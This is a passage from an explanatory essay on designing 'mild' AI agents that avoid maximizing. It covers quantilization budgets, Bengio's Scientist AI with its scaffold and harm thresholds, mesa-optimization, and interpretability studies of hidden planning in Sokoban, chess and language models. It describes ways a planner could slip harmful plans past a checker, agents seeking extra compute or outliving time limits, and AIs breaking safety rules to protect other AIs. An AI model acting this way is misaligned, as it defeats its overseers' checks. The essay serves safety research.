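The regress stops at a formula the researchers derived, which a designer could easily make milder by setting a minimum for c that applies even when computing is nearly free. Without that minimum, the ideal thinking time grows without limit as c approaches zero.

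Horvitz and Breese also consider an agent that aims for a fixed fraction of the full benefit as quickly as possible. With the same numbers, reaching 90% takes about 23 seconds without planning and 8.6 seconds with it. This target doesn't rise when the stakes do, so it is closer to a good-enough rule. But the agent still minimizes time, so it would have a reason to acquire more computers if that were an option.

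### Steps that happen because the code says so

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a simpler answer in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. It doesn't first work out whether the move would serve its goal, because working that out would also require moving data between registers. An agent that takes only the internal steps its overseer would approve of also follows its instructions without evaluating them first, though a programmer or a learning process may have produced those instructions because they seemed useful.

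This explains how the regress ends in any real machine, but it doesn't make the machine mild. An instruction to compare every plan and return the highest-scoring one is as fixed as an instruction to copy a number. Whether the fixed code is mild depends on what its programmers wrote or what training produced.

Training is harder to inspect. Christiano considers a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and selects those whose behaviour scores well. He warns that developers would have no control over the resulting agent's internal behaviour, which he expects would be optimized for whatever measure guided the search. Developers could make the search milder by selecting less strongly, but it might still find an agent that plans hard.

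Fixed code is also a limit only while the agent can't rewrite it, as Armstrong's satisficer could.

### One limit for every level

Making each level mild isn't enough if the agent can keep adding levels. If each level quantilizes its choice of procedure for the level below, selection compounds across levels as it does over a series of steps. Six levels with q = 0.1 could make a one-in-a-million plan nearly certain.

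A designer could instead give all the levels one shared allowance. To keep any plan from becoming more than 100 times as likely, the total must stay within 6.64 bits of selection. The lowest level could get half of this, 3.32 bits (q = 0.1), the next 1.66 bits (q = 0.32), the one above it 0.83 bits (q = 0.56), and so on, halving at each level. The total would never exceed 6.64 bits, even with infinitely many levels. An agent can therefore stay mild even if the regress never ends, as long as each level starts from a trusted base distribution and the permitted selection shrinks quickly enough.

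Time can be divided among the levels in the same way, with half a minute for the lowest level, a quarter of a minute for the next, and so on. A clock could enforce this fairly easily, as long as the agent can't start other programs that keep running after its time is up. The limit on selection is much harder to enforce, because a trained planner may leave no rejected drafts to count.

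## Can an agent reason at full strength about what is true and still decide mildly?

Limiting selection at every level of an agent's thinking is hard, but perhaps some levels don't need a limit. One proposal keeps only the agent's choice of action mild and lets it form its beliefs as well as it can, because questions of fact have right answers. Suppose the available evidence supports a 3% chance that the paint on a car will peel within a year. An agent that thinks for a minute may estimate 10%, and one that thinks for a century should get very close to 3%, but neither gains anything by going past 3%. An agent that wants a pink car, however, can always look for a plan that is slightly more certain to work.

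Good beliefs also protect a mild agent, which could check its plans thoroughly for hidden harm before settling for one that was good enough.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most developed design of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit the evidence. An inference machine answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories.

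Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a new paint equally well. One predicts that its fumes are harmless, and the other predicts a 20% chance of harm. Averaging the two gives a 10% chance of harm. Ordinary training can push a network towards a single good explanation, so it might keep only the first theory and output zero. Bengio's group therefore wants the world model to produce theories in proportion to their probability instead of searching for the one that scores highest. Forming beliefs this way, even at full strength, is not maximization in the usual sense.

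The group argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have few ways to act and no goals. Each question has one correct probability, given the theories and the evidence, so a perfectly trained inference machine could not choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have. A real network only approximates that probability, so it could still make such choices within its margin of error.

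*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in three stages. The first rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, it is a fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, but whether the Earth does so is a hypothesis the predictor has to judge for itself. This should keep the predictor from repeating what people tend to write or picking up their motives. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses the same design, suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs.

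In the second stage, developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data. No part of training may reward it for what happens after people read its answers, so developers cannot use reinforcement learning on real-world results or choose between saved versions by how well their published predictions turned out. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

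In the third stage, an ordinary program around the predictor, called the scaffold, makes all the choices, using rules people can read. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. For instance, raising the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds. Small increases can add up, as they do when an agent quantilizes many steps. If 1,000 releases each added 0.01, the total of 10 would turn a risk of 1 in 10,000 into one of about 69%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing a total budget among the releases.

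They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of the harm too far even with the scaffold's checks:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

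The argument depends on whether R and C really are small. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure means little without it, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once.

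Nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would prove much less. The paper sets out requirements for a system, not a finished system. Its guarantee also does not cover misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. The second exclusion matters more for a mild agent, because its decisions would happen in the scaffold around the predictor.

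### Questioners that only answer yes or no

Yudkowsky proposed a smaller version of the split in the role-playing fiction whose design rules forbid an AI to look for the best solution to anything. One part of the AI finds solutions and looks only a short way ahead, perhaps a day. A separate part, the questioner, then checks whether the solution would have effects over the next year. The questioner may think harder and further ahead than the solution-finder because it isn't looking for a solution. It answers only yes or no. Its answer can only set off a simple warning, and the solution-finder may not use that answer to shape its proposals. The two parts must also run different algorithms.

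A yes-or-no answer can have very little influence on which plan an agent chooses, however much reasoning went into it. Suppose a planner draws plans from a trusted base distribution until a separate reasoner approves one, and the reasoner approves 90% of them. No plan can then become more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely as it was under the base distribution, which is about 0.15 bits of selection. At that pass rate, the limit holds even if the reasoner is a hostile superintelligence. The reasoner could do more damage by rejecting nearly everything except the plan it favoured, but an engineer could monitor the pass rate and stop the agent if it fell too low. This is the best case for combining strong reasoning with mild choice, because the limit depends on how little the reasoner can communicate to the planner, not on whether the reasoner can be trusted.

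The protection weakens if the planner revises its plans in response to the answers. Suppose the questioner misses one harmful plan in 1,000. If the planner keeps rewording a harmful plan, and the misses are independent, it has about a 63% chance of getting a version through within 1,000 attempts. A planner that learned from each rejection could succeed much sooner. After a rejection, the agent should therefore stop, call a person, or draw an unrelated plan from the base.

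Scientist AI's designers similarly want to use it to check actions that less trustworthy AIs propose. They require the checking system to be at least as capable as the one it checks. *AI Safety* describes a case in which an agent proposes a software patch, Scientist AI forecasts the consequences, and other parts of the system provide independent verification and operational controls.

### "Will this plan work?" and "Which plan will work best?"

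Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that a plan for painting a car will work. Out of a million ordinary plans, it rates 10,000 at 0.99, and 99% of those work. It rates ten others at 0.999, but none of them works, because they all rely on the same mistake about how a new paint dries. It rates every other plan lower. A test of the predictor's accuracy would show almost nothing wrong, since 9,900 of the 10,010 plans rated at least 0.99 work.

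A customer who asks which plan will work best always gets one of the ten bad plans, while a customer who brings in one ordinary plan and asks whether it will work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having brought a bad one.

| How the customer uses the predictor | Chance of ending up with one of the ten bad plans | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| Brings one ordinary plan and uses it if it rates at least 0.99 | 0.1% | 98.9% |
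| Picks at random from all plans rated at least 0.99 | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| Takes the plan with the highest rating | 100% | 0% |

The predictor rates each plan the same in all three cases. Selection happens in the loop that runs through a million plans and keeps the top one. In the second row, the split works as intended. The predictor is as accurate as its designers could make it, the search covers every plan, and the mild choice keeps the risk low.

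Both of the customer's questions have right answers, so having a right answer doesn't make a question safe to pursue at full strength. More accurate beliefs would help with the ten bad plans, but they wouldn't fix a flawed goal. For example, if asked which plan is most likely to leave at least one car pink, a perfect predictor would correctly answer that it is taking over the paint factories.

Proposals for "tool AI", which gives advice and leaves people to act on it, involve the same search. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's case for such tools. Karnofsky compared them to Google Maps, which scores routes, displays the best and has no reason to trick anyone. In his description, a tool and an agent both work out which action would maximize some quantity, but the tool summarizes the result for a person, while the agent takes the action. The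 tool's safety therefore depends on the person who reads the summary. Gwern notes that a summary may leave out a serious drawback, and that people check less as they come to trust the tool.

*Tools want to become agents*, written in the spirit of Armstrong's argument about satisficers, describes one plan that such a search is likely to favour. The tool has to find the best use of its owner's money, energy and other resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be smarter than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without any wish for power, since the recommendation could be true.

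The proposal's defenders can partly reply by having the predictor average over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that searching for plans with an overconfident model turns up "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Suppose a predictor averages ten equally likely theories of how paint dries. A plan that one theory rates at 0.999 and the others at 0.5 gets only 0.55, so it no longer beats an honest plan. The search would have to find a plan that most of the theories overrate, which is harder, though theories that come from the same data may share a mistake. The more dependable reply is to ask the predictor only about plans that a mild planner has already produced.

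People can also get plans from a predictor without asking for the best one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines this approach. For example, a user might ask what report a research team would write, given that the team had solved some hard problem. The model then predicts a document under that condition, without comparing plans. But the condition, like a prompt, also selects among documents. If the condition has probability p, it can make any particular document up to 1/p times as likely. Hubinger's group warns that asking for more requires a less likely condition, which adds risk from whatever the model simulates.

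This risk can grow quickly as the request becomes more ambitious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor estimates that one report in 1,000 comes from a hostile AI posing as a research team, and that this AI always writes brilliantly. If people write a competent report one time in ten, a request for a competent report produces the AI's work about 1% of the time. If people write a revolutionary report only one time in a million, a request for one produces the AI's work 99.9% of the time. The predictor's output matches its estimates in both cases. Hubinger's group adds that conditioning on a good outcome can still be much better than hoping for one, mainly if the predictor estimates that a hostile superintelligence probably doesn't exist yet.

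### Choosing what to find out

Gwern's main objection applies even if nobody asks for a plan. To form good beliefs, a system has to choose what to look at, and choosing is what agents do. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, which new data to request and which experiments to run. Gwern collects dozens of results in which systems that made these choices well learned faster or performed better than systems that didn't make them.

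The gains can be very large. Suppose a workshop wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a paint starts to blister. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 tests, while always testing the middle of the remaining range would take ten. Gwern also points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict human moves from recorded games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained.

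Gwern adds a nearly trivial proof that an agent can always match a pure predictor. With enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it can take no actions except answering. A system that forms beliefs at full strength would therefore be an agent whose goal is knowledge. It would benefit from more computers and laboratories, and sometimes from making the world easier to predict, for example by closing roads so that it can forecast traffic accurately.

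Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can gather information without the predictor becoming an agent. Rules that people can inspect determine when the scaffold searches a database or runs a program. It may do so only to reduce the error in its answer to the current question, and the predictor receives the results only as further evidence. If a learned component picks the searches, designers should train it to reduce prediction error rather than to bring about any effect in the world.

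This settles what the agent's search should aim at, but not how hard the agent should pursue that aim. The most informative experiment on how factory owners respond to a takeover is to carry one out. Experiments in the outside world are actions, so the agent should choose them as mildly as any other action, for example by picking at random from the most informative tenth of the experiments people ordinarily run. Rereading a passage or thinking for another second is less worrying because it changes only the state of a computer, but an agent that weighs the value of each computation may still do a great many of them.

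Mild choice might not lose much here. Gwern cites a result that customers who compare two random queues and join the shorter one avoid most of the delay of joining a queue at random. Comparing three or more adds little. This result may not carry over to experiments, and the blistering test shows that careful choice can matter enormously, but a designer could at least measure how much of the benefit of careful choice a mild rule keeps.

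The essay's economic argument is harder to answer. Customers want tasks done, not just good advice on how to do them, and if human review takes half the time of each decision, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than twice as fast. This creates pressure to take people out of the loop, but not to abandon the split between reasoning and deciding, because a scaffold can act automatically and still choose mildly.

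### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some questions have no single right answer until someone answers them. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true because someone makes it. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a story about a prediction machine with this problem.

Suppose a bank's customers read a predictor's forecast of whether the bank will fail. If the forecast is 10%, most customers leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecast is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second leaves less uncertainty about the outcome, so its average penalty under the usual logarithmic score is lower (0.08 bits rather than 0.47). Training that rewarded the accuracy of published forecasts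 would therefore favour the one that makes the bank likely to fail.

Bengio and colleagues give a simpler example in which an accurate predictor can steer the outcome in either direction. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, so long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. (The printed formula has its inequality the wrong way round.) Any forecast in this range is therefore exactly right. A predictor that always published 3/4 would push the number up by about 50 over 100 steps, while one that always published 1/2 would not push it either way.

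John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offers one reply to Demski, which is that a predictor's model of the world may include a machine that makes accurate predictions, but the predictor need not recognize that machine as itself. It would then have no reason to use its own forecasts to influence events. This is plausible for a predictor that learns from old records. It doesn't help if developers keep training on how published forecasts turned out, because such training would reinforce the forecast of 99% whether or not the predictor had any concept of itself.

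Bengio and colleagues block that route by training only on data from before the predictor's release. They also have the predictor treat publication as an event with effects. The scaffold can then look for a forecast q that stays correct once people have read it:

q = Q(y, if the scaffold publishes q)

Here Q is the predictor's probability for the outcome y. The bank example has two solutions, 10% and 99%, and the scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule. If the rule is to prefer the solution with less predicted harm, for example, the scaffold publishes 10%. If no solution exists, it publishes the number that comes closest to being one, or nothing.

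This is a good answer because it moves the choice out of the predictor and into a rule that people can read. But the split between predicting and deciding can't be complete. When a forecast determines whether a bank survives, publishing it is an action, and the forecast's accuracy doesn't settle which action the scaffold should take. The ban on feedback may also be difficult to keep. A later training run may include records of what happened after earlier forecasts, and customers will prefer the company whose predictor has the better record. If other companies copy the predictors that win customers, the market will select predictors in the way the training rules forbid.

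As a further safeguard, Bengio and colleagues require training to treat equally likely futures alike. In the example with the moving number, a predictor with this symmetry must push equally hard in opposite directions at +5 and −5, so it can't steer towards +10 from both sides. It can still steer towards 0, because the symmetry allows a target there. The real world has few such exact symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

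### Hypotheses that contain agents

Forming beliefs means searching through hypotheses, and a wide enough search may find some that contain agents. Paul Christiano made this argument about Solomonoff induction, which favors short programs, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains it in detail. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. Intelligent beings may evolve there and work out that people in other universes use Solomonoff induction for important decisions. They could then make some easily located part of their universe match what those people observe. The program would predict perfectly until an important decision depended on its prediction, then give whatever prediction served the beings inside it.

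Past data can't distinguish such a program from an honest hypothesis, just as it couldn't separate the imitator's hypotheses about people from their reward-maximizing counterparts. Their relative weights therefore depend only on the lengths of the programs. Suppose an honest hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and predicts a 30% chance that a certain plan will end in disaster, while the rival predicts no chance. If the rival takes 1,020 bits, it has about a millionth of the honest hypothesis's weight, and the averaged risk stays at 30%. If it takes 990 bits, it has 1,024 times the weight, and the averaged risk falls to 0.03%. The rival might be shorter because the beings can concentrate on observers whose decisions matter, while an honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify which observer it is about.

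Real predictors have a practical defence because they lack the computing power to simulate whole universes. If each doubling of a program's running time reduced its weight as much as one extra bit of length, a program that took 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as its rival would be penalised as if it were 100 bits longer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts a similar effect without any deliberate penalty, because a predictor with limited computing power can't work out what a very demanding theory implies and so will tend to underrate it. No one has shown, either, that a program for an intelligent agent can be both short and fast. For present systems, these points seem a sufficient answer to the version of the problem that involves whole universes. They are less reassuring about a future predictor that could represent a scheming agent with little computation, without simulating the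 history that produced it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can have theories about malicious agents without being one. If such a theory came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data. The theory would also predict the harm the agent was going to do, so the scaffold would become more cautious.

That works for a theory about a malicious agent in our world, such as a fraudster whose emails are in the data. It works less well against Christiano's agents, who control what their hypothesis predicts and would make it predict no harm. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it measures danger by the ideal predictor's beliefs, so a predictor that matches those beliefs perfectly counts as safe even if they are wrong. Bengio and colleagues do say they assume a neutral starting distribution and an ideal predictor whose guarded answers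 are safe.

Yudkowsky's design rules instead limit what the AI reasons about. He considers an AI that starts to wonder whether hostile aliens have built the box it is in and will punish it unless it does what they want. Several of his other rules should make this harmless, but he prefers that the AI not model other minds at all. Such an AI no longer reasons at full strength about what is true. It could still learn how paint dries and how hot an oven should be, but it couldn't predict how a factory owner would respond to a takeover or whether a customer would like the colour.

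## Do trained networks plan internally, and can that planning be limited?

An engineer can limit a planner to considering ten plans instead of a million, but only if the engineer knows where the planner is. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs score well. If searching through plans improves the score, the network may learn to search, with no line of code that sets how many plans it compares or when it stops. A designer who wanted to make such an agent's reasoning mild would first have to find out whether it searches.

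### Search that nobody programmed

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

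A learned optimizer's objective may differ from the one its trainers used. Suppose trainers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to look for red things. In a building with blue doors, it would then search competently for red things instead of doors.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training favours such a search. Training supplies P bits of selection in total, and the agent meets N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building the ability to do x bits of search uses up f(x) bits of training. The total selection behind each decision is then

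(P − f(x))/N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest. Suppose each bit of search ability takes 1,000 bits of training, an invented figure. If the agent meets 100 kinds of situation, spending those 1,000 bits on ready-made rules gives it 10 bits in each one, so rules beat search. If it meets 10,000 kinds, the same 1,000 bits of rules give only 0.1 bits in each, and search wins. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it explains why a network that plays tic-tac-toe has no need to search and one that plays chess might.

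Researchers looking for planning inside a network may find that it represents its future steps, that these representations cause its moves, or that it compares alternatives by a score. Only comparing alternatives is search in the full sense. Being able to predict a network's future outputs from its internal activity proves very little about whether it plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its outputs are easy to predict several steps ahead, even though writing them requires no planning.

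### A network that pushes boxes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and others introduced a recurrent network, which carries its internal activity from one move to the next, and trained it by trial and error. They gave it no model of the game and no search program, but it played better when it processed the first board for several extra steps before moving.

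*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network of this kind with probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported reading off at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

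These representations also cause the network's moves. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activity so that it represented the long route. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time. On harder, standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box in a chosen direction about 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions and excluded pushes that would obviously have trapped the box.

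It was harder to establish whether the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues show cases in which it drops a blocked route and forms a longer one, but they describe this evidence as qualitative. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. They also found that the levels where extra thinking helped most were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

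Some of the same researchers later reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network starts partial routes at the boxes and at the targets, and extends both one square at a time. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow. If two routes for the same box remain, they suppress each other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

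The researchers call the network a learned optimizer, which seems right, though its score for routes is crude. Training slightly penalized each move, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect first. In one test, the researchers started it with two half-built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, that each needed two more squares to reach the target, and it chose the longer one.

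This makes the network look more like a satisficer than a maximizer. Once a route connects, the network strengthens it and deletes the others instead of checking whether a better one exists. Training can therefore unintentionally produce a search that stops at a good enough option. The option any satisficer accepts depends on the order in which it finds them, and here training determined that order too.

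### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a programmed tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

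A probe could predict with 92% accuracy where the network's side would move after the opponent's reply, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced its activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this at the square where the later move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. At the most important unrelated square, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%.

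Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move back to the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it. They say they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

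Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran that test on 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to begin either of two good lines. Disrupting the later move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, so it seems to compare the two lines. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, though the most distant were faint. Still, Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and competition between two lines doesn't show how the network scores them.

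### Rhymes and articles

Planning is useful to language models for a simpler reason, because the word a sentence will end on affects which words should come before it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal workings of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it performed several simple tasks. Hanna and Ameisen describe one of these tasks, which was to write a rhyming line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers changed what the model was planning to write, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

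Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it to fit. They tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. When "an" was correct, the largest model wrote it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

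The models' features for words like "accountant" helped produce "an". Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and making them five times as strong helped models that had failed. But the models rarely planned over a whole line. The larger models completed more than half of their couplets with a correct rhyme, yet seldom arranged the line to lead up to it.

Other studies disagree about how common such planning is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. They could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, more clearly in larger models. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information, while the others kept using the word they had to rhyme with. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to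 32 billion parameters. The results probably differ partly because the studies test for planning in different ways, and the stricter causal tests deserve more weight.

These experiments on open models test for a goal word and its effects, without testing whether the model compares several candidates. A model that chooses "rabbit" and writes towards it has a plan, but it may have taken the first rhyme it found. The evidence for full search is therefore strongest in a small network that plays one game, suggestive in chess, and weak in ordinary language models.

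### What a limit on outputs leaves untouched

KL divergence, like bits of selection, depends only on what an agent chooses, so a penalty on it doesn't affect a hidden search unless that search changes the network's output. The penalty could still discourage hidden search indirectly. A network earns no extra reward from a search that never affects its output, so a tight limit weakens the training incentive to develop hidden search. But if the base model already plans, the penalty pulls the trained model back towards a planner. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict people may well learn to optimize, because people often do.

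A sampling rule such as a quantilizer's acts even later, after the network has done the planning behind its current choice. It can disrupt a plan by choosing a different step, but the network may then plan around the disruption. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues forced a Sokoban-playing network onto a worse route. When they stopped, it usually found a better plan from its new position and followed it. An occasional random step may therefore only delay a harmful plan, unless the agent can't undo the step.

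Leela is the clearest case of cautious behaviour on top of full-strength planning. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move, often a sacrifice, at a middle layer, but its final choice was quieter and worse. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally. The later layers were replacing the winning move with a safer one.

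In 63% of these puzzles, the network still had the right move until its last processing step. This closely parallels an agent that searches hard and then chooses mildly. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the network's activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it found 71.7% of the missing solutions. An observer who saw only the safe moves would have underestimated the network's planning, and a fairly small internal change was enough to make the network act on that planning. A mild language model might behave similarly after further training, though the chess results alone don't show that it would.

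Limiting the computation behind each move doesn't necessarily limit planning either. The Sokoban network runs nine layers of computation before each move and loses 0.1 points per step, yet it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such circles on one set of levels, most of them starting in the first five steps. The network's plan improved about 60% faster per step during the circles than at comparable times. Forcing the network to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

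The network had learned to accept a small penalty in exchange for extra thinking time. Finishing a level earns 10 points and a four-step circle loses 0.4, so circling raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, they stood still more often, and the total number of steps used for extra thinking stayed about the same. To limit this network's planning, a designer would have to limit the total computation it does before committing to a move, including computation done while it appears to wander.

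### Can anyone turn the planning down?

Researchers can damage a network's planning. In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the Sokoban network's 96 channels of internal activity into 59 that store routes and 37 that do not. Erasing the information that the route channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels does not fully explain the difference.

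The researchers also strengthened the planning. Routes faded on boards much larger than the training boards, so they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. According to the paper's appendix, a larger factor of 1.4 could make the plan loop and fail, but the main text gives 1.4 as the factor used to solve a 40-by-40 level. Multiplying the same weights by less than 1 would presumably make long routes fade sooner, which is roughly the control a designer of mild agents would want.

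Sokoban is a poor test of whether such a dial leaves other abilities intact, because almost everything the network does well depends on planning. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment comes closer to reducing planning selectively. Switching off the features for planned words made the model worse at choosing "an" but barely affected its choice of "a", which models tend to write by default. But those features represent words like "accountant" wherever they occur, not planning itself, so removing them permanently would also remove some of the model's knowledge about accountants.

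A component that only passes a plan along would be a better target. Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. A developer could disable these five and check what else got worse. The model might still rhyme almost as well, since the other models refer back to the word they have to rhyme with. Even if this worked, it would remove only one kind of planning, because a model might plan a computer program or a negotiation with different components.

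Developers could instead try to prevent the search from forming. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training each system on a narrow range of tasks, which lowers N in their model. They also suggest penalizing computation time, so that the network has to learn ready-made rules during training. They speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a learned optimizer.

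Penalizing a network for the time it takes may lead it to learn to pursue simpler stand-ins for the real goal, because working out how each action serves that goal takes computation. People similarly evolved to care about food and avoiding pain instead of calculating how a stubbed toe will affect their chances of having children. A developer might end up with an agent that searches less but whose goal is too far wrong for mildness to help.

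Another suggestion is to program the search explicitly, with a limit the designer can see and adjust, so that the network has less need to learn its own. Leela gives some reason to doubt this. It has a programmed search, but its network learned to look ahead anyway, so adding one isn't enough to keep search out of the network. However, Leela's developers train the network to predict which moves the programmed search will favour, and a network with a different training target might not have learned to look ahead.

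Using less computation per move didn't prevent planning in Sokoban either. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning even in a version of the network without the repeated internal passes that the main network makes before each move. The experiments on Sokoban and Leela were designed to understand planning, not to remove it, so methods designed for removal might work much better. A convincing test would reduce planning by a chosen amount, confirm the reduction on unfamiliar tasks, and measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

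### How deep can a hidden plan go?

Hidden planning is easier to measure in steps than in bits. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested models on path-finding problems in networks of connected points, where each problem required a known number of planning steps. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and their training showed them only final answers. Tiny models trained from scratch discovered strategies of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples.

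If we know how many options each step has, we can convert the length of a plan into bits of selection. A seven-step plan with two options per step is one of 128 possible plans, so choosing it takes 7 bits. The table below lists the bits for the other depths and for problems with ten options per step.

| Models | Hidden steps | Bits, two options per step | Bits, ten options per step |
|---|---|---|---|
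| Tiny models | 3 | 3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 7 | 23.3 |

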